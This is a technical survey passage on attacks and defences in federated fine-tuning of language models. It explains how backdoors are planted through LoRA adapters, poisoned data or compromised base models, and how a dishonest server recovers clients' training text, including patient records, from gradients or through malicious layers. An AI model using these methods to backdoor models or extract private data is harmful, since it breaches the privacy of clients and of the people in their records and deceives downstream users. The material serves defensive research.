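A low-rank adapter can change a model in fewer ways than full training, so it might leave less room for an attack. The best-known evidence concerns ProAttack, a backdoor attack from *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023). The trigger is the wording of the prompt, and every poisoned example keeps its correct label. With full training, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on three text-classification datasets.

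The group later tested LoRA as a defence designed for attacks that leave labels correct. NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* gives the title of the 2025 paper as *Clean-label backdoor attack and defence*. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, LoRA cut attack success substantially and mostly preserved accuracy, but attack success rose again at higher ranks. Zhao Shuai, the first author, told Help Net Security that LoRA's role as a general defence "remains limited in practice" because the right rank depends on the task.

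*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) studies centrally trained models, mainly BERT-large. It finds that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full training did but was more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning.

Results on larger language models are less encouraging. Zhao, Hu and Liu's backdoors worked at rank 4. Safety removal worked at rank 32, and also in runs by Li and colleagues that trained even fewer weights than LoRA does. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 25 poisoned examples were enough to saturate a backdoor in a rank-16 adapter on a 1.5-billion-weight model. The dishonest server that Zhu and colleagues describe planted its backdoor almost every time, with both LoRA and full training.

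A backdoor may need only a low-rank update. For an input $x$, a rank-one change $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$ to a layer adds $u(v^{\top}x)$ to the output. If the trigger moves $x$ along $v$ and ordinary inputs have almost no component in that direction, the change pushes the output towards $u$ only when the trigger is present. Real models have many layers and inputs that separate less cleanly, but the example shows why a small rank does not in principle prevent a backdoor.

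Low rank may matter more for the speed of an attack. Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, trained an image classifier with 100 clients, five of them malicious. At rank 2, a backdoor took 53 rounds to reach 95% success, compared with 30 at rank 32. But the intended task also took longer to reach 95% accuracy, 12 rounds instead of 6. At both ranks, the model learned the intended task well before the backdoor.

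One possible explanation for these differing results is that low rank slows all learning, which hinders attacks that are already slow to learn. ProAttack may be one such attack, because its poisoned examples have correct labels and the model can fit most of them without using the trigger. Removing refusals takes a small change to behaviour the model already has, so it succeeds even at low rank. None of these studies tests this explanation. A fair test would run both attacks on one language model at several ranks and compare them once the model had reached the same accuracy on its main task.

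If the hypothesis is right, low rank helps most in a short run that stops as soon as the main task is learned. In a long run, it could do harm. When Vuillod and colleagues let the attackers stay for 200 rounds, backdoor success remained above 60% until about round 330 with full training, round 760 at rank 32, and beyond round 1,500 at rank 2. The weights moved much less at low rank, so honest training overwrote the backdoor more slowly. The differences between ranks were much smaller on another image dataset and almost disappeared with two attackers instead of five.

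Vuillod and colleagues also made the backdoor fade faster by resetting a different 1% of the adapter to its starting values every five rounds and letting the clients retrain it. At rank 2, the backdoor faded within a few hundred rounds, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. They have not tried this on language models, where a reset might also erase some of what honest clients taught the model about rare cases.

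## Judging how much training text an update reveals

A curious server follows the agreed procedure but searches each update for traces of the client's text. Under ideal conditions, it can recover that text almost word for word. In one test, a client computed a single gradient on 128 film reviews with Llama-2-7B, and the attack recovered more than 99% of the words. Most real runs are harder to attack, but some features that seem to protect clients offer little protection.

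### Why a gradient contains its inputs

A language model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and multiplies these vectors by weight matrices. Consider a layer $Y = XW$, where the $n$ rows of $X$ are the vectors of the client's $n$ tokens. The output for token $t$ in column $j$ is $\sum_i X_{ti}W_{ij}$, so a small change in $W_{ij}$ changes it in proportion to $X_{ti}$. Adding up the effect on the loss over all tokens gives

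$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}.$$

Let $x_t$ be the vector of token $t$, and let $G_{tj}$ be the entries of $\partial L/\partial Y$. Column $j$ of the gradient is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} G_{tj}\,x_t,$$

a weighted sum of the client's own token vectors. The server knows neither the weights $G_{tj}$ nor the client's tokens, but it sees the sums, and they all lie in the span of the token vectors (the set of all their weighted sums).

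If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, the span of the token vectors fills only part of the $d$-dimensional space, and a random vector has zero probability of lying in it. If the rows of $\partial L/\partial Y$ are also linearly independent, which usually holds in practice, the gradient's columns cover the whole span, which contains the vector of every token the client used. The server has the model, so it can test whether each vocabulary entry's vector lies in the span.

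Suppose that vectors have three numbers and the vocabulary has four words: "fever" (1, 0, 1), "cough" (0, 1, 1), "rash" (1, 1, 0) and "pain" (0, 0, 1). A client trains on "fever cough". If the gradient at $Y$ is (2, −1, 1) for "fever" and (1, 3, 1) for "cough", the client uploads

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\\1&3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\\1&3&1\\3&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

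In every column, the third number is the sum of the first two. The vectors for "fever" and "cough" also have this property, but those for "rash" and "pain" do not, so the server has identified "fever" and "cough" as the words in the client's text, though not their order. If the text had also contained "rash", the three vectors would generally span the whole space, and all four words would pass the test.

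The same reasoning applies to instruction tuning, where the loss covers only the response. The response tokens depend on the instruction through the attention layers, so the gradient contains the instruction's vectors too. The last token of each text is an exception, because it is a prediction target but never an input.

### From matching gradients to testing words

The first gradient inversion attacks used trial and error. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced gradient matching, in which the server starts with a random input $x'$ and label $y'$ and adjusts them to minimise

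$$\|\nabla L(x', y') - g\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient. This works better for images than for text, where the result is a vector somewhere between the vocabulary entries and choosing the wrong neighbour gives a different word.

LAMP, an attack from 2022, alternated between adjusting these vectors and searching over actual tokens, and used a language model to favour fluent text. It worked on very small batches. Recovery was measured with ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between the recovered and original text, on a scale from 0 to 100. In tests with GPT-2 on short sentences, LAMP scored 73.3 for a single sentence but only 8.9 for a batch of eight.

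Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *DAGER*, and their own attack scored 100 in both cases. The attack replaces most of the optimisation with the span test. The server first tests every vocabulary entry against the gradient of the first attention layer. In a batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens, this step reduced the candidates for the first word from about 50,000 to fewer than 300.

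DAGER recovers the order of the tokens using the second attention layer, whose input vectors depend on context. Most large language models are decoders, in which the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The server can therefore build each text from the beginning, adding one candidate token at a time and keeping only the versions whose new vector lies in the second layer's span. In the batch of 32, this second test left exactly the 32 correct first words.

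Encoder models such as BERT let every token affect every other, so the server has to test whole texts. DAGER's score on these models fell to 37.1 for batches of eight film reviews.

The table gives DAGER's ROUGE-1 scores for two decoders on film reviews.

| Model | Dimensions | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
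| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

DAGER fails on GPT-2 once the number of tokens reaches the number of dimensions. A larger model has more dimensions, so its gradient can expose more text. The largest batches took over two hours each on Llama-2-7B, which is little time for a server operator seeking a hospital's records.

Exact recovery also works on data other than text. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) recovers whole batches exactly by exploiting the many zeros that some networks produce, but standard language models lack the structure this method needs.

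### Mixed texts and inexact gradients

Newer attacks are designed to overcome two weaknesses in DAGER. It mixes up texts when many long ones contribute to the same gradient, and small numerical errors can make it reject the right words.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, address the first problem. Their attack, published in March, ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradients of the separate attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer. It assembles the best tokens into candidate texts with the help of a language model. It then calculates the gradient $g_i$ that each candidate would have produced and looks for a small set $S$ of candidates whose gradients add up to the one it received:

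$$g \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, g_i.$$

The attack picks the candidate that best matches $g$, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. This last stage contributes most to separating the texts, and removing it lowered the scores more than removing any other component.

Li and Li tested GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B on short sentences and on film reviews of up to 512 tokens. On GPT-J-6B, SOMP and DAGER both scored above 99 on ROUGE-1 for a single long review. With eight reviews, SOMP scored 88.4 and DAGER 69.3. With sixteen, the reported scores were 76.4 and 31.6, but the paper labels the measure inconsistently. SOMP still recovered some text from batches of 128 on the two larger models.

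Sixteen reviews can contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice the number of dimensions in GPT-J-6B. Having more tokens than dimensions defeats the exact span test but does not guarantee the text is safe. The attack also takes little computation. For sixteen long reviews on GPT-2, it took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, June 2026) addresses the second problem. Rounding or noise tilts the span slightly, so the true token vectors lie near it but not in it, and a strict test rejects them. The attack starts from random vectors, moves them to minimise their distance from the spans at the first 15 layers, and then picks the vocabulary entry nearest to each one.

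On Gemma-3-4B-IT, a decoder, TIGER scored 92.2 for eight texts of 16 tokens each, compared with 85.8 for DAGER. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder, TIGER scored 60.3 for sixteen texts of the same length, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. Each result covers only ten batches, and the server was given the number and length of the texts in advance, which a real server might have to estimate.

### What a LoRA update still reveals

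SOMP and TIGER both work from gradients of the full weight matrices. With LoRA, the server receives only changes to the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output for token $t$, $W_0x_t + BAx_t$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \sum_t g_t\,(Ax_t)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \sum_t (B^{\top}g_t)\,x_t^{\top}.$$

Each row of the gradient of $A$ is still a weighted sum of the client's token vectors. But for an adapter of rank $k$, this gradient has only $k$ rows, so the server receives at most $k$ independent sums.

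At the first step of a standard run, $B$ is zero, so the gradient of $A$ is also zero and only $B$ changes. The gradient of $B$ contains the token vectors after multiplication by $A$, which reduces each vector to $k$ numbers. The span test can then work only if the client used fewer than $k$ tokens, which means at most seven at rank 8.

From the second step, $B$ is no longer zero, so $A$ starts to change. A client that takes several local steps therefore reveals some direct sums of its token vectors even in the first round. Freezing $A$, which is one way to combine adapters exactly, would prevent this for the whole run. The update to $B$ would still depend on the text, so freezing $A$ would make recovering the text harder without ruling it out.

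In the toy example, a rank-1 adapter might give the server only the sum (2, 1, 3). Neither "fever" nor "cough" is a multiple of this vector, so the test for single words fails. The server can still recover the text by trying all six pairs of words, because only "fever" and "cough" can produce the sum. This search is harder than testing single words. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 entries makes about 8 billion pairs, and the number of combinations grows steeply with each further token.

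Published results are consistent with this. Petrov and colleagues report scores of 94 to 95 with LoRA at rank 256, whereas the adapters in the attack experiments described earlier had ranks between 2 and 32. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) state in *MineGrad* that DAGER needs a rank at least equal to the number of tokens. In their tests on 16-token texts, DAGER's performance dropped sharply below rank 16.

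Their own attack, published in August, recovers 16-token texts almost perfectly from rank-4 adapters, but it requires a modified model, so it does not show what a curious server can do. The server alters the base model before the run so that its layers pass the token vectors along almost unchanged. It also sends out altered adapters and an altered final layer. Each column of the gradient for one adapter matrix then consists almost entirely of one token's vector, so four layers with rank-4 adapters reveal 16 tokens.

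The altered adapters also reverse the usual starting values, so that the matrix that multiplies the input is zero and the other is not. As a result, the client's first gradient contains the token vectors directly. With 64 texts in a batch, Sami and colleagues recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens. They did not try to keep the model useful, and whether clients would notice depends on how much they trust the server.

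*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs images from LoRA updates to vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. The adapters weakened the signal, and because the position vectors were frozen, the server had no information about where each patch belonged. The server got this information by making clients train position vectors as well. The paper concludes that LoRA alone does not prevent leakage.

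A curious server could also collect more sums without altering anything. If the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer each have an adapter, the three adapters receive the same token vectors, so rank 8 gives up to 24 sums instead of eight. Later rounds may add more, because the embeddings are frozen and a client that trains on the same text again feeds the same vectors into the first attention layer. At rank 8, one adapter there could reveal up to 800 sums over 100 rounds. Many of them may be too similar to separate from rounding error, and the idea needs testing. But an operator who measures leakage one round at a time could underestimate it.

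### Conditions that decide the real risk

Taking several local steps before uploading gives limited protection. With plain gradient descent, the update is the sum of the gradients from all steps, so it still consists of weighted sums of token vectors. When Petrov and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 16 short reviews in small batches, DAGER scored 98.4 after two passes over the reviews and 96.0 after twenty. A learning rate five times higher reduced the score to 84.2 after ten passes, probably because the weights moved further between steps. SOMP gave similar results, scoring 95.7 after twenty passes.

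If the embeddings are frozen, new text adds new vectors at the first attention layer, but repeated passes over the same text do not. In Ye and colleagues' safety-removal experiments, a client could process 160 different examples in a round. At 100 tokens each, that is 16,000 tokens, about four times the number of dimensions in a 7-billion-weight Llama model. Recovering whole texts from such an update should be much harder than in the published tests.

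Recovering a list of the words used may be easier. In Llama models, each token enters the first attention layer as the same vector wherever it appears, so repeated tokens add nothing to the span. A text of 16,000 tokens could easily contain fewer than 4,096 different ones. If the clients train the full attention matrices, the server might be able to list every token they used, including drug names and parts of surnames, without learning the order. Clients that also train the embeddings may reveal this list directly, because in some models only the input embeddings of tokens in their text change.

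Adam, an optimiser common in language-model training, rescales the change to each weight separately, so its updates generally do not lie in the span. Its first step keeps little more than the sign of each number. In the toy example, this turns the first two columns into (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), up to a common factor, and "fever" no longer passes the test. Adam's rescaling breaks the exact method but does not remove the information, and an attack designed for Adam might recover it.

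For a fixed number of tokens, a few long texts are easier to recover than many short ones. Kalikman and colleagues added slight noise to the gradients of batches with 128 tokens in total. TIGER's recovery score was 91.2 when the tokens formed one text and 39.7 when they formed eight. A client that trains on one long patient record at a time is therefore more exposed than one that mixes several short records in each batch.

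The evidence conflicts on whether lower numerical precision stops DAGER. Petrov and colleagues report scores above 99 for DAGER at 16-bit precision, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Kalikman and colleagues found that DAGER's score fell to zero when they stored gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format with coarse rounding. TIGER's score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, so 16-bit gradients are not a defence against it. The two groups used different models and may have rounded different quantities. DAGER also depends on a cut-off for how close to the span a vector must lie, and a cut-off that suits one set-up may be too strict for another.

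Noise has a stronger effect. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on Gemma-3-4B-IT for 16-token texts, after Kalikman and colleagues added noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the gradient.

| Attack and batch | No noise | $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER, one text | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TIGER, one text | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
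| DAGER, eight texts | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TIGER, eight texts | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The smallest amount of noise tested stops DAGER but not TIGER, at least for small batches, so an operator who tested only DAGER would have overestimated the protection. The attacks were tested only up to $\sigma = 10^{-3}$, while the model's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly changed until $\sigma$ exceeded $10^{-2}$. Some noise levels between these two may block the attack with little loss of accuracy. These experiments give no formal guarantee because they add noise without the clipping and accounting that differential privacy requires.

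Averages like these can also mislead, because a score of 20 could mean that the server recovered only common words or that it recovered a patient's name and diagnosis. The test texts were mostly film reviews, encyclopedia passages and short example sentences. SOMP favours fluent text, so it may do worse on record numbers and abbreviations. The span test does not depend on fluency and should find a rare surname as easily as a common verb.

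The last condition is the number of clients whose updates the server sees only as a sum, as with secure aggregation. If each client takes one gradient step, the sum has the same form as a gradient on their combined text. Ten hospitals with 16 notes each then look to the server like one client with a batch of 160. If the notes average 25 tokens, the total is 4,000, still below the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, so the span test could in principle succeed on full gradients. At 250 tokens per note, the total is 40,000 and the test fails. Even when the test succeeds, the server does not learn directly which hospital a note came from, though the text may identify it. If the server can see each hospital's update separately, it can attack each batch of 16 notes on its own, however many hospitals take part.

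## Deciding how far to trust the server and the base model

A client in a federated run trains whatever model the server sends it. A dishonest server can choose weights that make this training store the client's text in recoverable form, or it can alter the finished model. The supplier of the base model can plant a backdoor before the run starts. Clients can guard against several published server attacks by fixing the base weights and accepting only standard LoRA adapters, but no check on the files can show that the base model was free of backdoors.

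### Weights that store the training text

A curious server has to recover text from sums over many tokens, and it fails when the sums contain too many tokens. A dishonest server can choose model weights that keep the tokens separate. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) did this in *Decepticons* without adding any layers to the model.

Their attack collects three kinds of information. The gradient of the embeddings reveals which tokens the client used and roughly how often. To find each token's position, the server gives many rows of the feed-forward layers the same random weights but different thresholds. Each row records the sum of all token vectors that fall on one side of its threshold, and subtracting neighbouring rows isolates individual vectors, which contain the position. Finally, the server alters an attention layer so that every token vector carries part of the first token of its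 text, which serves as a label for tokens that come from the same text.

On GPT-2, the attack placed over 90% of tokens in their exact positions for single texts of more than 1,000 tokens. When updates from more than 100 users were combined, with texts of 32 tokens, it recovered almost all the tokens and placed over half correctly. The server needs to send malicious weights in only one round. It can send normal weights before and after, and the next model overwrites the evidence.

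The largest model in these tests had 124 million weights, and each client sent a single gradient. Clients that train LoRA adapters on the attention matrices would not send the embedding and feed-forward gradients that the attack uses. Many also use Adam, whose updates combine gradients from successive steps.

*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroImprint, an attack designed for these conditions. The server adds a small trainable network, called a parallel adapter, beside the embedding layer. The adapter compresses each token vector, from 768 numbers to 64 in BERT, then joins the vectors of one record into a single long vector $x$.

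A memorisation layer then receives $x$. All its neurons have the same random weights $r$, so a record gets the same score, $r \cdot x$, at every neuron. Different biases and a custom activation function give each neuron its own interval, and a neuron responds only to scores inside that interval. If neuron $i$ responds and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, the gradients of its weights and bias are

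$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \delta_i x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i.$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient $\delta_i$ gives $x$. Suppose a record has the vector (2, −1, 3) and $\delta_i$ is 0.1. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 1, the weights change by (−0.2, 0.1, −0.3) and the bias by −0.1, so the server recovers (2, −1, 3) exactly. Adam changes the weights and bias by amounts of about the same size, so the server recovers only the signs, (1, −1, 1). With 64 signs per token, the server can often find the right word or a similar one.

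The attack loses records that share an interval. If $m$ intervals are equally likely and the client has $d$ records, the chance that a record has an interval to itself is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{d-1} \approx e^{-d/m}.$$

Shi and colleagues used 2,000 neurons against a client with 800 records, which gives 67%. The table shows what they recovered from a dataset of questions about patient records. Similarity measures how close the recovered text is in meaning to the original, and 1 is a perfect match. The two largest models used LoRA in their other layers.

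| Model | Recovered, plain gradient descent (%) | Similarity | Recovered, AdamW (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.6 | 0.96 | 75.1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 68.8 | 0.96 | 73.9 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 77.6 | 0.96 | 73.6 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 75.0 | 0.97 | 72.3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 74.3 | 0.98 | 69.6 | 0.89 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 72.9 | 0.97 | 70.0 | 0.89 |

Across the four datasets, the lowest rate was 53%, although the abstract gives a range of 59% to 79%. In one patient record recovered after training with AdamW (a variant of Adam), most diagnoses and drug names were intact, while small words and some numbers were wrong. Shi and colleagues used another language model to tidy the text, and the result read well but gave a false time of death.

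To set the intervals, the server needs text that resembles the client's. When Shi and colleagues used a different question-answering dataset for this, the share of records they recovered from GPT-2 ranged from 25% to 74%.

Secure aggregation doesn't stop the attack, because the server sends the working adapter to one client and gives the others a copy whose neurons almost never activate. The summed update to the memorisation layer then comes almost entirely from the chosen client. Recovery rates stayed about the same with 5 to 25 clients.

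### Why the extra layer is hard to notice, and why it can't use LoRA

The adapter adds the same number to every entry of a record's token vectors. Many language models then apply LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the adapter adds 5 to (1, 2, 3), the result is (6, 7, 8), and LayerNorm turns both vectors into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The later layers therefore receive the same input with or without the adapter.

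This proof doesn't cover Llama or Qwen models, which use RMSNorm. RMSNorm rescales a vector without subtracting the mean, so adding 5 to each entry of (1, 2, 3) changes the output from (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) to (0.85, 0.99, 1.14). Shi and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy only for GPT-2, where it was at most 1.1 percentage points.

The proof also implies that the attack should fail. If the added number can't affect the loss, its gradient is zero, and so are all the gradients in the memorisation layer, leaving nothing to recover. But the experiments did recover text from BERT and GPT-2, which use LayerNorm, so the cancellation was probably not exact in practice. The adapter may therefore be easier to notice than the proof suggests.

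The attack still works when clients use LoRA in every layer except the memorisation layer, because it only needs gradients to pass back through the other layers. With rank-8 adapters in those layers, it recovered 63% to 80% of records. The memorisation layer has to store a different vector in each neuron, so an update that holds hundreds of records needs a rank in the hundreds. At rank 8, every row of the update would be a mixture of the same eight vectors.

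This requirement makes the layer large. With 2,000 neurons, 384 tokens per record and 64 numbers per token, it has about 49 million weights, or 750 times as many as a rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. By the formula above, recovering 90% of the 800 records would take about 7,600 neurons, and so nearly four times as many weights.

### A backdoor added after the last round

A server can also follow the procedure until the end and then alter the finished model. Zhu and colleagues describe a server that makes a medical model advertise a clinic. It fine-tunes the model once, after the last round of averaging, because honest training would weaken a backdoor planted earlier.

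The server could write its poisoned examples without seeing any client text. Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with other sources of text on Llama-3.1-8B, using one medical dataset and full training. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, gave the answers to ordinary questions a score out of 10.

| Source of the poisoned examples | Attack success (%) | Quality on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
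| No attack | – | 7.69 |
| Invented by a language model | 93 | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32 | 5.75 |
| The clients' real data | 95 | 7.47 |
| Text recovered from updates, completed by GPT-4.1 | 95 | 7.41 |
| Text recovered from updates, completed by DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 7.04 |

Invented examples planted the backdoor almost as reliably as real data, but they damaged the model's ordinary answers. The server recovers client text mainly to avoid this damage. Preventing recovery would therefore make the attack easier to notice but would not stop it.

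The server doesn't need exact records. It gives an unordered list of recovered tokens to GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, which writes typical questions and answers for the domain. Each pair has a clean version and one with the trigger and the advertisement, and the final fine-tuning uses a mixture of both.

In the main experiments, four clients took four training steps per round with five examples per step, and the server analysed the updates from every fifth round. The table gives the range of attack success rates. The first two columns cover four datasets of medical, mental-health and legal questions, and the last covers two of those datasets.

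| Model | Full training (%) | LoRA, rank 1,024 (%) | LoRA, rank 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95–100 | 88–100 | 72–75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75–100 | 76–100 | 92–95 |

Quality on ordinary questions never fell by more than 0.65 points in these runs, and it often rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the examples written by stronger models improved the answers' style. The scores may also favour the attack, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers and was also one of the two models that wrote the examples.

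These LoRA ranks are unusually high. Zhu and colleagues had difficulty training at rank 256 or below, and text recovery should also work less well at those ranks.

Averaging the updates took 4.5 seconds per round. For each client in a round that the server analysed, recovering tokens took another 26 seconds and writing the examples took 25. With four clients, this added about 200 seconds to the round. Over the whole run, the attack added about 91 minutes to the 9 minutes of averaging, including 6 minutes for the final fine-tuning. An attacker could save most of this time by analysing 5% of the updates instead of 20%, which still gave success rates of 90% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B.

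The attack also succeeded at least 98% of the time when the server saw only summed updates, because the server needs to know what kind of text the clients hold but not which client holds it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server might have simpler options, such as adding hidden instructions to each user's prompt. Even a perfect check of the model file would miss those instructions, so clients that care about this threat should run the finished model themselves.

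### A base model that arrives compromised

If the supplier of the base model plants a backdoor, every client starts with it, and honest training produces no unusual updates for the server to reject.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, studied an indirect version. The server uses a compromised language model to generate 10,000 training examples, some with a trigger and a false label. It trains a small classifier, DistilBERT, on these examples and sends it to the clients as their starting model. The clients then train it on clean data for 50 rounds. The table compares this attack's success with that of a single malicious client that didn't scale up its update.

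| Federation and task | One malicious client (%) | Poisoned starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clients, film reviews | 64–66 | About 100 |
| 100 clients, news | 7–8 | 94–96 |
| 10 clients, film reviews | 100 | About 100 |
| 10 clients, news | 99 | 96–99 |

In the large federation, honest clients diluted the malicious client's updates but hardly weakened the backdoor already in the base model. With ten clients, both attacks worked. A small group of hospitals therefore has as much reason to worry about a malicious member as about a backdoored base model.

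*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) tests clients whose models have different architectures, so the server can't average their weights. Instead, the clients train on a shared synthetic dataset and exchange their predictions on it. A compromised language model writes the dataset, so each exchange reinforces the backdoor. With 50 clients and non-IID data, this attack, Fed-EBD, succeeded 86% of the time on film reviews and 72% on news, while an attack by one malicious client succeeded less than 1% of the time. With five clients, Fed-EBD did worse than the single-client attack, at 64% against 74% on reviews and 20% against 42% on news. The paper's general claim that Fed-EBD is more effective therefore holds only for the larger federation.

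*Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a third design, in which the server averages models of the same architecture and then trains each averaged model to imitate the clients' models. Clean local training may weaken the backdoor, but if every client's model still has it, the server's models relearn it.

In the two 2023 studies, the attacker compromises the language model through its system prompt (a set of standing instructions), not its weights. Downloaded weights don't normally come with an attacker's system prompt, so this threat fits a hosted service or a packaged application better. The experiments also provide little evidence about backdoors in a large model's weights. Training a LoRA adapter can counteract such a backdoor, but the backdoor stays in the frozen weights and would return if the adapter were deleted.

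### What clients can check

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the base model's hash with the supplier's | Changes made after the supplier released the model | A backdoor planted by the supplier |
| Compare hashes with other clients in each round | Different weights sent to a chosen client | Bad weights sent to everyone |
| Compare the layers with an agreed list | NeuroImprint's extra adapter | Attacks that use only the expected layers |
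| Run only a fixed architecture | Extra layers, new connections or custom activation functions | Malicious weights in an approved architecture |
| Inspect the weights | Repeated rows and strange biases | Disguised versions of known attacks, and new ones |
| Require attested hardware | A server program other than the agreed one | Flaws in that program or the processor, and later changes |
| Compare the model with the previous round | A sudden large change | Small changes, and anything present from the start |

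A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. In a LoRA run, the base weights should never change, so clients can check almost the whole model before every round by comparing hashes. This would block attacks that need an altered base model, such as the one by Sami and colleagues that recovered text from rank-4 adapters. FedEx-LoRA makes the check harder because it changes the base weights in every round.

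The shared adapter does change, so clients have to compare its hash with one another through a channel the server doesn't control. The comparison would expose the version of NeuroImprint that targets a single client, but not a version that sends the same adapter to every client and recovers their records without knowing whose they are.

Clients can easily check the layers if they have agreed on a design. NeuroImprint adds millions of weights and a non-standard activation function, so a client that accepts only LoRA adapters on the attention matrices would reject it. A client that installs whatever adapter the server supplies would let it through.

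The server can still choose the weights when the architecture is fixed, and Fowl and colleagues designed their attack for clients that verify the architecture. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes another server attack that leaves the architecture unchanged. The attack requires known limits on the input values but no sample of similar data. It also assumes that each client sends one gradient computed on all its data, which is unusual for language models.

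Clients can also inspect the weights for signs of an attack. Shi and colleagues recommend searching for the repeated rows and unusual biases that NeuroImprint leaves, and they expect disguising these would weaken the attack. Fowl and colleagues consider inspection unreliable, because an attacker can add a little noise to repeated rows or arrange the weights in many other ways. Neither group tests a disguised attack against a detector. Inspection takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

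Comparing successive models works best against sudden changes. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the first five and last five layers changed between rounds. Their final poisoning step changed them 2.9 times as much as an average round on one dataset and 2.4 times as much on another. They don't report how much normal rounds varied, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. An attacker could also avoid detection by limiting the size of the change. To stop an attack that steals text in a single round, a client has to compare the models before it trains, but in the first round it has no earlier model to compare against.

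Clients can get stronger evidence by recomputing the average. If ten hospitals share their adapters with one another, each can calculate the final model and reject any other version. But every hospital then sees the others' updates and could try to recover text from them. Zhu and colleagues point to ELSA, a secure aggregation protocol that guards against malicious participants, but note that such protocols are resource-intensive for models with billions of weights. Checking only the adapters should take fewer resources.

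Attested hardware, like that in Google's newer keyboard system, can prove which program the server runs. If that program only averages updates and signs the result, the operator can't read individual updates or fine-tune the model unnoticed before release. Clients still have to review the program and check the signature on the model they deploy.

A client that can't verify the final model can train it further on its own clean data to weaken a possible backdoor. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, this reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 80% after 20 steps, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100, with five examples per step. The test covered only one model and one dataset, and a backdoor designed to survive further training might fade more slowly.

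## Memorised text in the shared model, and protections against leakage

A client's text can leak even if nobody else sees its updates. The shared model learns from every client's records, and anyone who can query it may recover parts of them. In one federated run, a model with 13 billion weights completed about 2% of the tested emails almost word for word when given the first 80% of each. Encrypting the updates does not reduce this leak, and adding noise reduces it but usually makes the model less accurate.

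### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a model to output its training text. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) use a common definition of memorisation. They split a training text into a prefix $p$ and the passage $s$ that follows. The model has memorised $s$ if, given $p$ and always choosing the most likely next token, it outputs $s$ exactly. Their passages are 50 tokens long, and they also count near-copies.

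In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a client trained on it. The answer can be sensitive. If the clients trained only on records of HIV patients, confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

A simple attack compares the shared model with the base model:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log P_{\text{shared}}(x) - \log P_{\text{base}}(x).$$

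Common phrases score low because both models give them a high probability. Text from the training data tends to score higher because training raised its probability. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tests fifteen attacks on centrally trained LoRA models, five of which use the base model as a reference. It reports an AUC of 0.775 under conservative training settings, where AUC is the chance that a random training record scores above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing would give 0.5. Clients in a federated run normally hold both models and can make the same comparison.

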